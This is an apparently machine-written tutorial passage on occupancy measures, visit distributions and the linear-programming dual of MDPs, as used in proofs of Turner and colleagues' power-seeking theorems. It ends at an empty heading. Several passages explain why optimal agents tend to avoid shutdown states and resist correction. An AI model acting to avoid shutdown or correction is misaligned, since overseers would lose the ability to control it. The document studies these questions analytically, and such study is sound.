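# Occupancy measures and the linear-programming view of optimal policies in power-seeking proofs

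## What is a Markov decision process, and what do power-seeking theorems say about one?

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of repeated choice. An agent in some state takes an action, moves to a next state that may depend partly on chance, and then chooses again. The agent is whatever picks the actions, and can be as simple as a thermostat. The model came out of operations research in the 1950s and is named after the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov. It is now the usual setting for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from reward.

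Power-seeking theorems are results about Markov decision processes. They describe environments in which, for most of the goals an agent could have, it does best by keeping its options open, which often means avoiding anything like an off switch. Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, treats them as a family of attempts to formalize an older, informal argument about artificial intelligence. One such attempt is *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which Alexander Turner, Logan Smith, Rohin Shah, Andrew Critch and Prasad Tadepalli describe as giving the first formal theory of how optimal policies tend to behave. They first posted the paper in 2019, and it appeared at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2021. Their claim uses several ordinary words in exact senses, which need to be defined first.

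### States, actions and a six-state example

A finite Markov decision process has a finite set of states and a finite set of actions. Its transition function, T, gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, regardless of how the agent got there.

Here is a process with six states and two actions, left and right. Each action leads to one next state with certainty.

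| State | Left leads to | Right leads to |
|---|---|---|
| S (start) | C | H |
| C | O | O |
| H | A | B |
| O (off) | O | O |
| A | A | A |
| B | B | B |

S is like a fork in a building. The left branch is a corridor, C, that ends at O, where the agent is off. The right branch opens into a hall, H, with two rooms beyond it, A and B. The agent has a real choice at H but not at C, where both actions lead to O.

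O, A and B are terminal states, meaning that every action taken in one of them leads back to the same state. Despite the name, the process does not stop there. The agent stays in that state and collects its reward at every step, forever. Turner and colleagues point out that models of real tasks often represent shutdown as a terminal state, and the mathematics allows a goal to give that state a high reward.

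A five-state variant of the example leaves out C, so left leads from S directly to O. C offered no choice, but removing it changes the timing. The agent can now be off after one step, while A and B are still two steps away. Some of the theorems are sensitive to this difference in timing.

### Rewards and discounting

A reward function, R, assigns a number to each state, and the agent collects that number whenever it is there. For six states, a reward function is a list of six numbers. Textbooks often define rewards differently. *Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), for example, assigns them to pairs of a state and an action and keeps them between 0 and 1. Turner and colleagues assign rewards to states only and allow any real numbers. This is the special case in which the reward ignores the action, and it suits their argument, which depends on swapping rewards between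 states.

The power-seeking theorems also start from a "rewardless" process, which has states, actions and a transition function but no reward function. This makes it possible to keep the environment fixed and ask how the best behaviour changes as the reward varies. One illustration is Pac-Man with its maze and ghosts but without its scoring rules, which any other scoring rules could replace.

The last component is the discount rate γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, so at γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts about 35 per cent as much as an immediate one. Turner and colleagues let γ vary and include both extremes as limits. Only the next state matters as γ approaches 0, and only the long-run average reward matters as γ approaches 1.

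### Policies and their value

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy picks one action for each state, for instance "right at S, left at H". A randomised policy gives each action a probability, as when the agent tosses a coin at S. Both depend only on the present state, and such policies are called stationary. More elaborate policies may depend on the whole history.

The value of a policy π from a state s is the expected discounted sum of the rewards that follow, counting the reward of s itself:

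V^π(s) = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …], with s₀ = s.

In the six-state example a deterministic policy can take only three routes from S, and their values are easy to write down.

- Left: R(S) + γR(C) + γ²/(1 − γ) · R(O)
- Right, then left: R(S) + γR(H) + γ²/(1 − γ) · R(A)
- Right, then right: R(S) + γR(H) + γ²/(1 − γ) · R(B)

The fraction equals γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ + …, the discounted total for a stay that begins at step two and never ends.

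Suppose states C and A have reward 1 and the other four states have reward 0. Going left is then worth γ, because the agent visits C once. Going right and then left is worth γ²/(1 − γ), because the agent then stays in A forever. At γ = 0.9 these values are 0.9 and 8.1, so going right is better. At γ = 0.1 they are 0.1 and about 0.011, so going left is better. The two are equal at γ = ½. Whether an action is optimal therefore depends on the reward function and the discount rate as well as the environment.

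### One policy that is best from everywhere

*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy as optimal if no other policy has a higher value from any state. The same policy must therefore be best from S, from H and from every other state. With the rewards above and γ = 0.9, the policy "right at S, left at H, anything elsewhere" is optimal. Its value is 10 from A, 9 from H, 8.1 from S, 1 from C, and 0 from O and B.

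Every finite Markov decision process with discounted rewards has a deterministic policy that is optimal from all states simultaneously, even when compared with randomised policies and policies that remember the past. This is not obvious, because the best plan from one state could conceivably require a sacrifice at another. Agarwal and colleagues prove the result in full, Belomestny and colleagues refer readers to earlier theorems, and Turner and colleagues cite Martin Puterman's textbook on Markov decision processes.

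Once the agent is in a state s, what can happen next depends only on s and the agent's later choices, so the best total still available, V*(s), is the same whatever route led there. The agent therefore gains nothing by remembering the route. The value of each action at s is R(s) plus γ times the average of V* over the states to which the action may lead. Choosing at random between actions gives a weighted average of their values, which can't exceed the largest of them, so the agent loses nothing by always taking one of the best actions. Doing this in every state gives a deterministic policy.

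It remains to check that this policy really earns V* from every state. Because the policy always takes an action with the largest offer, V* satisfies the equation

V*(s) = R(s) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, π(s)) V*(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The policy's own value, V^π, satisfies the same equation with V^π in place of V*. Let d be the largest gap between the two in any state. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves γ times an average of gaps, so d can be at most γd. Since γ is below 1, d must be 0, and the policy earns exactly V*.

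With two actions and six states there are 2⁶ = 64 deterministic policies, so finding the best value means taking a maximum over a finite list. Turner and colleagues consider only deterministic stationary policies, and by the theorem this does not lower the best attainable value. There can be more than one optimal policy. In the example at γ = 0.9, only the choices at S and H matter, so 16 of the 64 policies are optimal, and all 16 behave the same way starting from S.

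### The informal argument behind the theorems

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves from harm and acquire resources, among other tendencies, "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, put the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so agents with very different final goals will often pursue the same intermediate ones. For example, an agent whose goal lies in the future can usually do more for it by continuing to exist, so it has a reason to survive even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. Bostrom was uneasy with Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. He pointed out that people have no drive to fill out tax returns, even though filing one serves many ends.

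Others thought the worry was misplaced. Turner and colleagues cite Yann LeCun, Anthony Zador and Melanie Mitchell, among others, for the possibility that it comes from attributing human instincts to machines. The dispute was hard to settle in prose, partly because the thesis is about "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations" and doesn't specify how wide.

Markov decision processes make these phrases precise. A final goal becomes a reward function, and a situation becomes a state in a rewardless process. Turner and colleagues treat optimal policies as a reasonable stand-in for highly intelligent agents. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it at a state by averaging, over many reward functions, how well an optimal agent can do from there. One action is more power-seeking than another if it leads to states where this measure is higher.

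### What Turner and colleagues claim

The main claim is that in environments with certain symmetries, an agent does best under most reward functions by seeking power. Seeking power here means keeping its options open. "Most" means that, among the ways of reassigning the same rewards to different states, at least as many make seeking power better as make it worse, so it need not mean "nearly all".

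In the six-state example, going right at S keeps a choice open and going left does not. The theorem implies that going right is optimal for most reward functions at every discount rate, but it allows many exceptions. For example, if O has reward 1 and every other state has reward 0, going left as soon as possible is optimal for every γ strictly between 0 and 1.

The claim has two versions. One holds at every discount rate, but it requires an exact match between the options that follow the two actions, a condition that Turner and colleagues call hard to satisfy. The other applies much more widely and concerns agents that maximise average reward over the long run. Such agents tend not to end up in any one terminal state when others are within reach, so if that state represents shutdown, they tend to avoid shutdown. In the Pac-Man position that Turner and colleagues discuss, the player dies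 by going left, whereas the other directions leave thousands of possible long-run outcomes open. For most reward functions, an agent that maximises average reward therefore does not go left, even though most of those functions do not resemble the game's real score.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their results "do not mathematically prove that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power". One reason is that many real tasks are only partially observable, so the agent cannot see the full state. The other is that learned policies are rarely optimal. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli start from the same two limitations and study a broader range of decision-makers.

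In his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) goes further, suggesting that an intelligent agent would very probably resist correction because most possible goals conflict with human ones. This assumes that the goal an AI system ends up with is something like an arbitrary pick from all possible reward functions, which the theorems do not show. The 2019 paper grants that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but adds that this may be hard.

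The claim is about optimal policies, but the proofs work mostly with visit distributions, which are vectors that record how often the agent occupies each state. Policies that visit the same states at the same times earn the same total under every reward function, and the 64 policies in the example produce only three different sequences of events from S. The proofs compare the set of visit distributions available after one action with the set available after another.

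## What is an occupancy measure, and how is it computed?

A visit distribution is a list of numbers, one per state, that describes how often an agent is in each state when later visits count for less. A visit at step t counts γᵗ, the same weight that a reward at step t has. For a policy π and a start state s, the entry for a state s′ is

f(s′) = Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s′),

where the sum runs over t = 0, 1, 2, … and P(sₜ = s′) is the probability that the agent is in s′ at step t. The word "distribution" suggests numbers that sum to 1, but these usually sum to more. In the six-state example, an agent that starts in O never leaves it, so at γ = ½ its entry for O is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2.

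The discount factor γ can be treated as the probability that the process continues after each step. The process is then still running at step t with probability γᵗ, so f(s′) is the ordinary expected number of visits to s′ before the process ends. At γ = ½, the agent makes two visits on average across all states, counting the one to its start state.

### The three vectors of the six-state example

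With γ = ½, an agent that starts at S and goes left is in S at step 0, in C at step 1, and in O from step 2 onwards. Its occupancy measure has entries 1 for S, ½ for C, and ¼ + ⅛ + … = ½ for O. The same calculation gives the entries for the other two routes.

| Route from S | S | C | H | O | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Right, then left | 1 | 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 | 2 |
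| Right, then right | 1 | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ | 2 |

Turner and colleagues write F(s) for the set of all visit distributions that deterministic policies produce from s. Here F(S) has three members, F(H) has two and F(C) has one. They formalize the number of options the agent has in a state as the size of this set.

Randomised policies also have visit distributions. If the agent tosses a fair coin at S and always goes left at H, the entries are 1 for S and ¼ each for C, H, O and A. This distribution is the average of the first two rows, and its entries again sum to 2.

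### The matrix formula

Summing the series by hand is easy when every route ends in a terminal state, but awkward when the agent moves in loops or at random. Linear algebra gives the sum in every case.

Let T be the square matrix whose entry in row s′ and column s is the probability of moving from s to s′ under the policy π. Let e be the vector with 1 for the start state and 0 everywhere else. Then Te lists the probabilities of being in each state after one step, and Tᵗe lists them after t steps. The visit distribution is therefore

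f = e + γTe + γ²T²e + …

Multiplying both sides by γT gives the same series without its first term. So f = e + γTf, which rearranges to (I − γT)f = e, where I is the identity matrix. Hence

f = (I − γT)⁻¹ e.

The inverse of I − γT exists when γ is below 1. If (I − γT)x = 0 for some vector x, then x = γTx. Each column of T consists of non-negative numbers that sum to 1, so multiplying a vector by T cannot increase the sum of the absolute values of its entries. That sum for x is therefore at most γ times itself, so it must be 0. The only solution is then x = 0, which means the square matrix I − γT is invertible.

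For the left route, we can solve f = e + γTf one state at a time. The entry for S is 1, because the agent starts there and never returns. The entry for C is ½ × 1 = ½. The agent arrives in O either from C or from O itself, so f(O) = ½f(C) + ½f(O), which gives f(O) = ½. These three entries are the first row of the table, computed without an infinite sum.

Column s of (I − γT)⁻¹ is the visit distribution from s, so one inversion gives the distributions for all start states. In *Dual Representations for Dynamic Programming and Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Bowling and Schuurmans use a rescaled version of this matrix, which they note is a variant of the "successor representation" that Peter Dayan had proposed earlier for predicting future states. They need the whole matrix because a visit distribution from one start state gives no apparent way to improve a policy.

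Many authors put the current state in the rows of T instead of the columns. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), for example, multiplies the inverse on the left by a row vector. Both layouts give the same numbers, but mixing them leads to errors.

### Counting actions as well as states

The occupancy measure keeps the same count for pairs of a state and an action:

x(s, a) = Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s and aₜ = a).

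*Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Liu and Li, 2026) uses this definition, following Puterman's textbook. Summing x(s, a) over the actions gives f(s). If the policy depends only on the current state, then x(s, a) is f(s) times the probability that the policy picks action a in state s.

The occupancy measure is more detailed than the visit distribution. At C both actions lead to O, so the choice there doesn't affect how often the agent is in any state, but it determines whether the ½ is assigned to "C, left" or "C, right". The example's 64 deterministic policies produce eight different occupancy measures from S, but only three visit distributions.

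Turner and colleagues don't need the extra detail in x because their rewards depend only on the state. Rewards that also depend on the action require x, as does finding an optimal policy by linear programming. In the linear program, x is the unknown, and the equation f = e + γTf, rewritten in terms of x, gives the flow constraints.

### Two conventions for the total

Each row of the table sums to 2, which is 1/(1 − γ) at γ = ½. Some authors multiply every entry by 1 − γ so that the total becomes 1. The left route then has ½ for S, ¼ for C and ¼ for O.

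The unscaled version appears in the work of Turner and colleagues and of Liu and Li, in RL Theory's online lecture notes *The Fundamental Theorem*, and in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a paper on agents that optimise an imperfect stand-in for the intended reward. Wang and colleagues scale the measure to total 1, as do the economics survey, Cevher's lecture slides for a course at EPFL (2025), and Milosevic and Scherf's *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

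The scaled version is a probability distribution, which Milosevic and Scherf describe as the result of averaging over a random time. If the process may stop after every step, the scaled version gives the probability that the agent is in each state when the process stops. Values computed from it are 1 − γ times the actual values, so they must be divided by 1 − γ. At a fixed γ, scaling can't change which policy is best.

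Two other papers use the term for different quantities. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) applies "occupancy measure" to the long-run share of time spent on each state-action pair, with no discounting. For the left route, this share is entirely in O. The discounted and long-run shares differ less in the economics survey's model of when to replace an engine. Starting from a good machine, the scaled discounted shares of its two states are 0.6897 and 0.3103, whereas the long-run shares are 0.6667 and 0.3333, because discounting gives more weight to early steps. Guo and Laurière (2026), in *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games*, study problems that end at a fixed time and keep a separate distribution over state-action pairs for each step. Adding up the entries is a quick way to find out which convention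 a paper uses.

### Value as a dot product

The dot product of two lists of numbers is what you get by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A policy's value from a state is the dot product of its visit distribution from that state and the reward vector r, which lists R(s′) for every state s′. The proof changes the order of a sum:

V^π(s) = Σₜ γᵗ Σ_s′ P(sₜ = s′) R(s′)
= Σ_s′ R(s′) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s′)
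= Σ_s′ f(s′) R(s′).

The first line is the definition of value, with the expected reward at each step written out as a sum over states. The second line groups the terms by state. Reordering the infinite sum is valid because the absolute values of the terms add up to at most the largest absolute reward times 1/(1 − γ). RL Theory gives the corresponding proof for state-action pairs.

The earlier reward function gives 1 to C and A and 0 to the other states. At γ = ½, the three rows of the table have values ½, ½ and 0, the same tie as before. If O also gets reward 1, the values become 1, ½ and 0. The vectors haven't changed, so the routes don't need to be worked out again.

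This separates the environment from the goal. The vectors in F(s) depend on the transition function and the discount rate but contain no rewards, while r contains nothing else. An optimal agent at S has the value

V*(S) = the largest of f·r over the vectors f in F(S),

and this holds for every reward function. A question about which actions most goals favour thus becomes a question about a fixed set of vectors and how often each one wins as r varies.

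The separation has two limits. First, the discount rate appears in the vectors, although we naturally think of an agent's patience as part of what it wants. Turner and colleagues handle this by treating each visit distribution as a function of γ. Second, a dot product can only express goals that add up rewards visit by visit. It can't express the goal of spreading visits evenly, or of staying close to another agent's pattern of behaviour. Milosevic and Scherf treat such goals as nonlinear functions of the occupancy measure. The theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* are about reward functions on states, so they don't cover these goals.

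### Getting the policy back

An occupancy measure also determines how the agent acts in every state it visits. The probability of action a in state s is

π(a | s) = x(s, a) / f(s), whenever f(s) is above 0.

For the agent that tosses a coin at S and then goes left at H, x is ½ for "S, left" and ½ for "S, right", and f(S) is 1, so the formula gives each action a probability of ½. At H, x is ¼ for "H, left" and f(H) is ¼, so the formula gives left a probability of 1.

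*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* mistakenly includes an extra factor of 1 − γ in this formula, which would make the action probabilities in a state sum to 1 − γ instead of 1.

The formula gives 0/0 in a state the agent never visits, and any choice of action there is consistent with the occupancy measure. An agent that goes right at S and left at H never reaches C, O or B, so 2³ = 8 deterministic policies share its occupancy measure. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) states that two policies with the same occupancy measure must be the same, which is false for these eight. Guo and Laurière avoid the problem by matching each measure with a set of policies. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026), restating a theorem from Puterman's textbook, also avoids it by leaving the policy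 arbitrary in unreachable states. The match between policies and occupancy measures is one-to-one if every state has a positive chance of being the starting state.

The gap matters when "optimal" means best from every state. With rewards of 1 for C and A again and γ = 0.1, going left at S is best. The policies "left at S, left at H" and "left at S, right at H" have the same visit distribution from S. But an agent that starts at H earns about 0.11 if it goes left and nothing if it goes right. Turner and colleagues therefore state that a policy is optimal exactly when its visit distribution from each state is a best one for that state.

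### Policies with memory add nothing new

Memory can't raise the best attainable value, and it doesn't let an agent reach any occupancy measure that a memoryless agent can't. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) proves that a memoryless policy, possibly randomised, can reproduce the occupancy measure of any history-dependent one.

The recovery formula turns the occupancy measure of a policy with memory into a memoryless policy with the same occupancy measure. Let x be the occupancy measure of the policy with memory, let f(s) be the sum of x(s, a) over actions, and let m be the memoryless policy with m(a | s) = x(s, a)/f(s), chosen arbitrarily where f(s) is 0. Where an action leads doesn't depend on what the agent remembers, so f(s′) equals the starting weight of s′ plus γ times the visits arriving from all pairs (s, a). Replacing x(s, a) by f(s)m(a | s) gives f = e + γTf, where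 T is the transition matrix of m. The only solution to this equation is the visit distribution of m, so m has the same visit distribution as the policy with memory. Multiplying by m(a | s) shows that their occupancy measures are also equal.

Suppose an agent starts in O and alternates between the two actions, left first. At γ = ½, its count for left is 1 + ¼ + 1/16 + … = 4/3, and its count for right is 2/3. A memoryless agent that picks left with probability 2/3 at every step has the same counts, but it behaves differently because it will sometimes go left twice in a row.

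RL Theory notes that the matching policy can also depend on where the agent starts. Suppose an agent goes right at S, and at H it goes left if it started at S but right if it started at H. It ends up in A from S and in B from H. For either start, some memoryless policy matches this behavior, but no single memoryless policy matches it for both.

In *On the Occupancy Measure of Non-Markovian Policies in Continuous MDPs*, Laroche and Tachet Des Combes (2023) acknowledge that textbooks had reported the result for decades when states and actions are countable. They extend it to continuous spaces and also find cases where it fails because the occupancy is infinite. This cannot happen in a finite process with γ below 1, where total occupancy is always 1/(1 − γ), so the power-seeking proofs can ignore policies with memory without losing any pattern of visits.

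### Two properties that the proofs use

Every visit distribution has the same total, 1/(1 − γ), whatever the policy and start state. At step t the agent must be in some state, so the probabilities for that step sum to 1 and, after discounting, contribute γᵗ to the total. Summing over all steps gives 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

It follows that if one visit distribution is at least as large as another in every entry, the two are identical, because extra time in one state must come out of the time spent in others. It also follows that adding a constant c to every reward raises the value of every policy by c/(1 − γ), so the ranking of the policies doesn't change.

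The total grows without limit as γ approaches 1, and values usually do too. Turner and colleagues correct for this when they define POWER, their formal measure of an agent's power in a state. They first subtract the agent's initial presence in the state, which the agent can't control. This leaves a total of γ/(1 − γ), so they multiply by (1 − γ)/γ to bring it to 1.

Second, each entry of a visit distribution is a rational function of γ, meaning one polynomial divided by another. For the left route, the entry for O is γ²/(1 − γ). If an agent alternates forever between two states, the entry is 1/(1 − γ²) for the state it starts in and γ/(1 − γ²) for the other.

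The proof applies Cramer's rule to (I − γT)f = e. This rule expresses each unknown in a system of linear equations as a ratio of two determinants. The denominator is the determinant of I − γT, and the numerator is the determinant of the same matrix with one column replaced by e. Every entry of these matrices is a constant or a linear function of γ, and a determinant is a sum of products of entries, so both determinants are polynomials in γ of degree at most the number of states. The denominator is never 0 for γ below 1, because I − γT is invertible. For the left route, the rule gives γ²(1 − γ)² divided by (1 − γ)³ as the entry for O, which simplifies to γ²/(1 − γ).

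Turner and colleagues make two small errors in this step. Their proof applies Cramer's rule to the inverse of the matrix instead of the matrix itself, and it omits a transpose that their column layout requires in the equation for values. The lemma is still correct.

For a fixed reward function, the difference between two policies' values is also a rational function of γ, so it is either 0 everywhere or 0 at finitely many points. With rewards of 1 for C and A, the value of going left minus that of going right and then left is γ(1 − 2γ)/(1 − γ), so for γ strictly between 0 and 1 the two policies tie only at γ = ½. Since there are finitely many deterministic policies, the set of optimal ones can change only finitely many times as γ rises. The set therefore stays the same once γ is close enough to 1, which allows Turner and colleagues to define the optimal policies at γ = 1 as a limit.

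## How does finding an optimal policy become a linear program?

A linear program is the problem of choosing numbers to maximize or minimize a weighted sum of them while keeping other weighted sums of them within fixed limits. The weights are constants, so no unknown is multiplied by another. Software solves such problems quickly, and there is also a way to prove that a proposed solution is optimal.

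Finding an optimal policy doesn't look like a linear program at first. Take the six-state example with γ = ½, and give O reward 1, H reward 0.3, B reward 0.9 and the other states 0. Suppose the agent goes left at S with probability a and left at H with probability b. Its value from S is

0.6 − 0.1a − 0.45(1 − a)b.

The last term multiplies the two unknowns together because the choice at H matters only if the agent gets there. In a larger environment, the choices along every route multiply in the same way. Cevher (2025), in *Lecture 3*, lists the resulting non-convex objective among the basic challenges of reinforcement learning.

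Finding an optimal policy becomes a linear program if we solve for something other than the policy itself. The unknowns are the state values in the primal program and the occupancy measure in the dual, and the two programs have the same optimal value.

### The primal program: values as unknowns

The optimal value V*(s) equals R(s) plus γ times the largest average of V* that any action offers. Taking a maximum is not a linear operation. But a number is at least as large as the maximum of a list exactly when it is at least as large as every item on the list, so one inequality per action can replace the maximum:

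V(s) ≥ R(s) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′), for every state s and action a.

Many choices of V satisfy these inequalities. For instance, adding the same positive constant to every entry of one solution gives another. V* is also a solution, and it is the smallest one in every state. If V is any solution and π is any policy, we can apply the inequality for π's action at s, then again at the next state, and so on. After n steps, V(s) is at least the expected discounted reward of those n steps plus γⁿ times the expected V of the state the agent has reached. The last term vanishes as n grows, so V(s) ≥ V^π(s). Taking π to be optimal gives V(s) ≥ V*(s).

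One can therefore find V* by pushing the values down as far as the inequalities allow. Let μ(s) be starting weights, non-negative numbers that sum to 1 and describe where the agent begins. The primal program is

minimise Σ μ(s)V(s), subject to the inequalities above.

The six-state example has six unknowns and twelve inequalities, one for each state-action pair. Four states have two actions with the same effect, so only eight of the inequalities are distinct.

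| Choice | Inequality | Right side at V* | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, left | V(S) ≥ ½V(C) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| S, right | V(S) ≥ ½V(H) | 0.6 | 0 |
| H, left | V(H) ≥ 0.3 + ½V(A) | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| H, right | V(H) ≥ 0.3 + ½V(B) | 1.2 | 0 |
| C, either | V(C) ≥ ½V(O) | 1 | 0 |
| O, either | V(O) ≥ 1 + ½V(O) | 2 | 0 |
| A, either | V(A) ≥ ½V(A) | 0 | 0 |
| B, either | V(B) ≥ 0.9 + ½V(B) | 1.8 | 0 |

For the terminal states, the inequalities rearrange to V(O) ≥ 2, V(B) ≥ 1.8 and V(A) ≥ 0. Taking the smallest values allowed, we get V(C) = 1, V(H) = 1.2 and then V(S) = 0.6. The slack of an inequality is the amount by which its left side exceeds its right.

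### The dual program: visits as unknowns

Suppose all the starting weight is on S, so that the primal program minimises V(S), and someone doubts that 0.6 is the minimum. Three of the inequalities settle the matter. Multiply the one for "S, right" by 1, the one for "H, right" by ½ and the one for B by ½, and add them up:

V(S) + ½V(H) + ½V(B) ≥ ½V(H) + 0.15 + ¼V(B) + 0.45 + ¼V(B).

V(H) and V(B) cancel, leaving V(S) ≥ 0.6. The multipliers 1, ½ and ½ are the discounted visit counts of an agent that goes right at both S and H.

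This is no coincidence. Multiply the inequality for each pair (s, a) by some number x(s, a) ≥ 0, add all of them, and collect the terms in V on the left:

Σ_s′ V(s′) · [Σₐ x(s′, a) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) x(s, a)] ≥ Σ x(s, a) R(s).

The unmarked sums run over all pairs (s, a). If the bracket equals μ(s′) for every state s′, the left side is the quantity that the primal program minimises, and the right side is a lower bound on it. The best bound of this kind comes from the dual linear program:

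maximise Σ x(s, a) R(s),
subject to Σₐ x(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) x(s, a) for every s′, and x(s, a) ≥ 0.

The equations, called flow constraints, require the visits to a state to equal its starting weight plus the discounted visits arriving there. Wang, Lizotte and colleagues (2008) derive the same program with calculus in *Dual Representations for Dynamic Programming*. They attach a multiplier to each inequality, differentiate with respect to V and set the result to zero, which again makes V cancel out.

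Every occupancy measure satisfies the flow constraints, because they are the equation f = e + γTf written out by action, with μ in place of e. Conversely, any x that satisfies the constraints defines a policy through the formula x(s, a)/f(s), and x is that policy's occupancy measure by the earlier argument about policies with memory, which used only the flow equations and non-negativity. The feasible points of the dual program are therefore exactly the occupancy measures of all policies, including randomised ones, and the objective at each point is the value of the corresponding policy.

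In the example, let p be x(S, left) and q be x(H, left). The flow constraints fix the rest, up to how the agent splits its visits between actions that do the same thing. The visits to C and to O are ½p each, the visits to H are ½(1 − p), those to A are q, and those to B are ½(1 − p) − q. The objective becomes

0.6 − 0.1p − 0.9q,

with p between 0 and 1 and q between 0 and ½(1 − p). The product has gone, because q counts the discounted visits on which the agent goes left at H and so already includes its chance of getting there. Both coefficients are negative, so the best choice is p = q = 0. That gives one visit to S, half a visit to H and half a visit to B, worth 0.15 + 0.45 = 0.6.

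### Weak duality, strong duality and slack

Weak duality is the statement that no feasible x (one that satisfies the dual constraints) is worth more than the objective of any feasible V. The proof takes two lines:

Σ μ(s)V(s) = Σ x(s, a) [V(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]
≥ Σ x(s, a) R(s).

The first line uses the flow constraints. The second uses the primal inequalities and the fact that x is never negative.

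Any feasible V therefore gives an upper bound on what every policy can earn from the starting weights. The six values, which anyone can check against the table, and a route that earns 0.6 together prove that 0.6 is the most an agent can earn from S.

By strong duality, the two programs have equal optimal objectives. This holds for any linear program with a finite optimum, and Wang and colleagues invoke that general theorem. For a Markov decision process with discounting, there is a more direct proof. V* is feasible for the primal program, and the occupancy measure of an optimal policy is feasible for the dual. The primal objective at V* is Σ μ(s)V*(s). The dual objective is what the optimal policy earns from the same starting weights, which is the same number. By weak duality, neither objective can be improved, so both solutions are optimal. This proof relies on the existence of one policy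 that is best from every state.

Subtracting the right side of weak duality from the left gives an exact formula for the gap:

Σ μ(s)V(s) − Σ x(s, a) R(s) = Σ x(s, a) · slack(s, a),

where slack(s, a) = V(s) − R(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′). No term on the right can be negative. The two sides of weak duality are therefore equal exactly when every product is 0, which means that every pair (s, a) has either no visits or no slack. This condition is complementary slackness. At V* it amounts to something quite intuitive: an optimal policy spends no visits on an action that loses value.

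At V*, the slack of an action is the loss from taking it once and behaving optimally afterwards. Going left at S leads to C, which has value 1, or 0.5 after discounting. The optimal value at S is 0.6, so the loss is 0.1. Going left at H loses 0.9. The formula also gives the loss of a whole policy. An agent that goes right at S and left at H makes half a discounted visit to "H, left", so it loses 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and its policy has value 0.15. The objective 0.6 − 0.1p − 0.9q is the same formula, with the slacks as coefficients.

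### What the starting weights do

When all the weight is on S, the primal program minimizes only V(S), and V* is not its only solution. V(C) can be anything from 1 to 1.2 without raising V(S). If V(C) is 1.2, the slack on going left at S is 0, although going left still loses 0.1. So the slack measures an action's loss only when the values are the true optimal ones. The converse of complementary slackness also fails, since an action with no slack in some primal solution may still be suboptimal.

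The dual solution is also incomplete because, like any occupancy measure from a single start state, it doesn't specify what the agent does in the states it never visits, which here are C, O and A.

Positive weights on every state remove both problems. V* is the smallest feasible V in each state, so raising V above V* in any state now raises the objective. Neu and Okolo (2022), in *Efficient Global Planning in Large MDPs via Stochastic Primal-Dual Optimization*, state that V* is the unique solution when the starting distribution covers the whole state space. In the dual program, f(s) is at least μ(s), so the formula x(s, a)/f(s) never becomes 0/0. Policies and occupancy measures then correspond one to one. The example's 64 deterministic policies now have 64 different occupancy measures, compared with eight when the only starting state was S.

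With the original rewards and a weight of one sixth on each state, the primal objective is (0.6 + 1 + 1.2 + 2 + 0 + 1.8)/6 = 1.1. The optimal visits are

| | S | C | H | O | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 7/12 | 2 |

and they earn 0.5 from O, 0.075 from H and 0.525 from B, again 1.1. The agent still goes right at S and right at H. Other positive weights would change every number in the row but leave the set of optimal policies alone. Wang and colleagues describe the weights as arbitrary for the primal program, as long as they are positive, and not at all arbitrary for the dual, where they decide what the visit counts mean.

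Power-seeking proofs put all the starting weight on a single state. Turner and colleagues define F(s) by the visits of an agent that starts at s, so choices at states it never visits have no effect, which is why the 64 policies gave only three vectors. This simplification seems right for asking what an agent at S will tend to do, but one might worry about it because an optimal policy must also be best from the unvisited states.

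Suppose a best vector from S comes from a policy that takes action a at S. The agent starts at S, so by complementary slackness the constraint for a at S has no slack at V*. A policy that takes a at S and a slack-free action at every other state is then optimal from every state. An action at S is thus part of some fully optimal policy exactly when some best vector from S starts with it. Turner and colleagues state this as a lemma about the probability that an action is optimal.

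They call the equation V*(s) = max f·r, with f ranging over F(s), the "well-known dual formulation" of optimal value. It is closely related to the dual program but not identical, because the dual program maximizes over an infinite region of occupancy measures, while F(s) contains only the finitely many that come from deterministic policies. The two maxima agree because some deterministic policy is always optimal or, in geometric terms, because a linear objective always reaches its maximum at a corner of the region. The proofs need only this equation, which doesn't depend on any duality theorem.

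### Where the method came from

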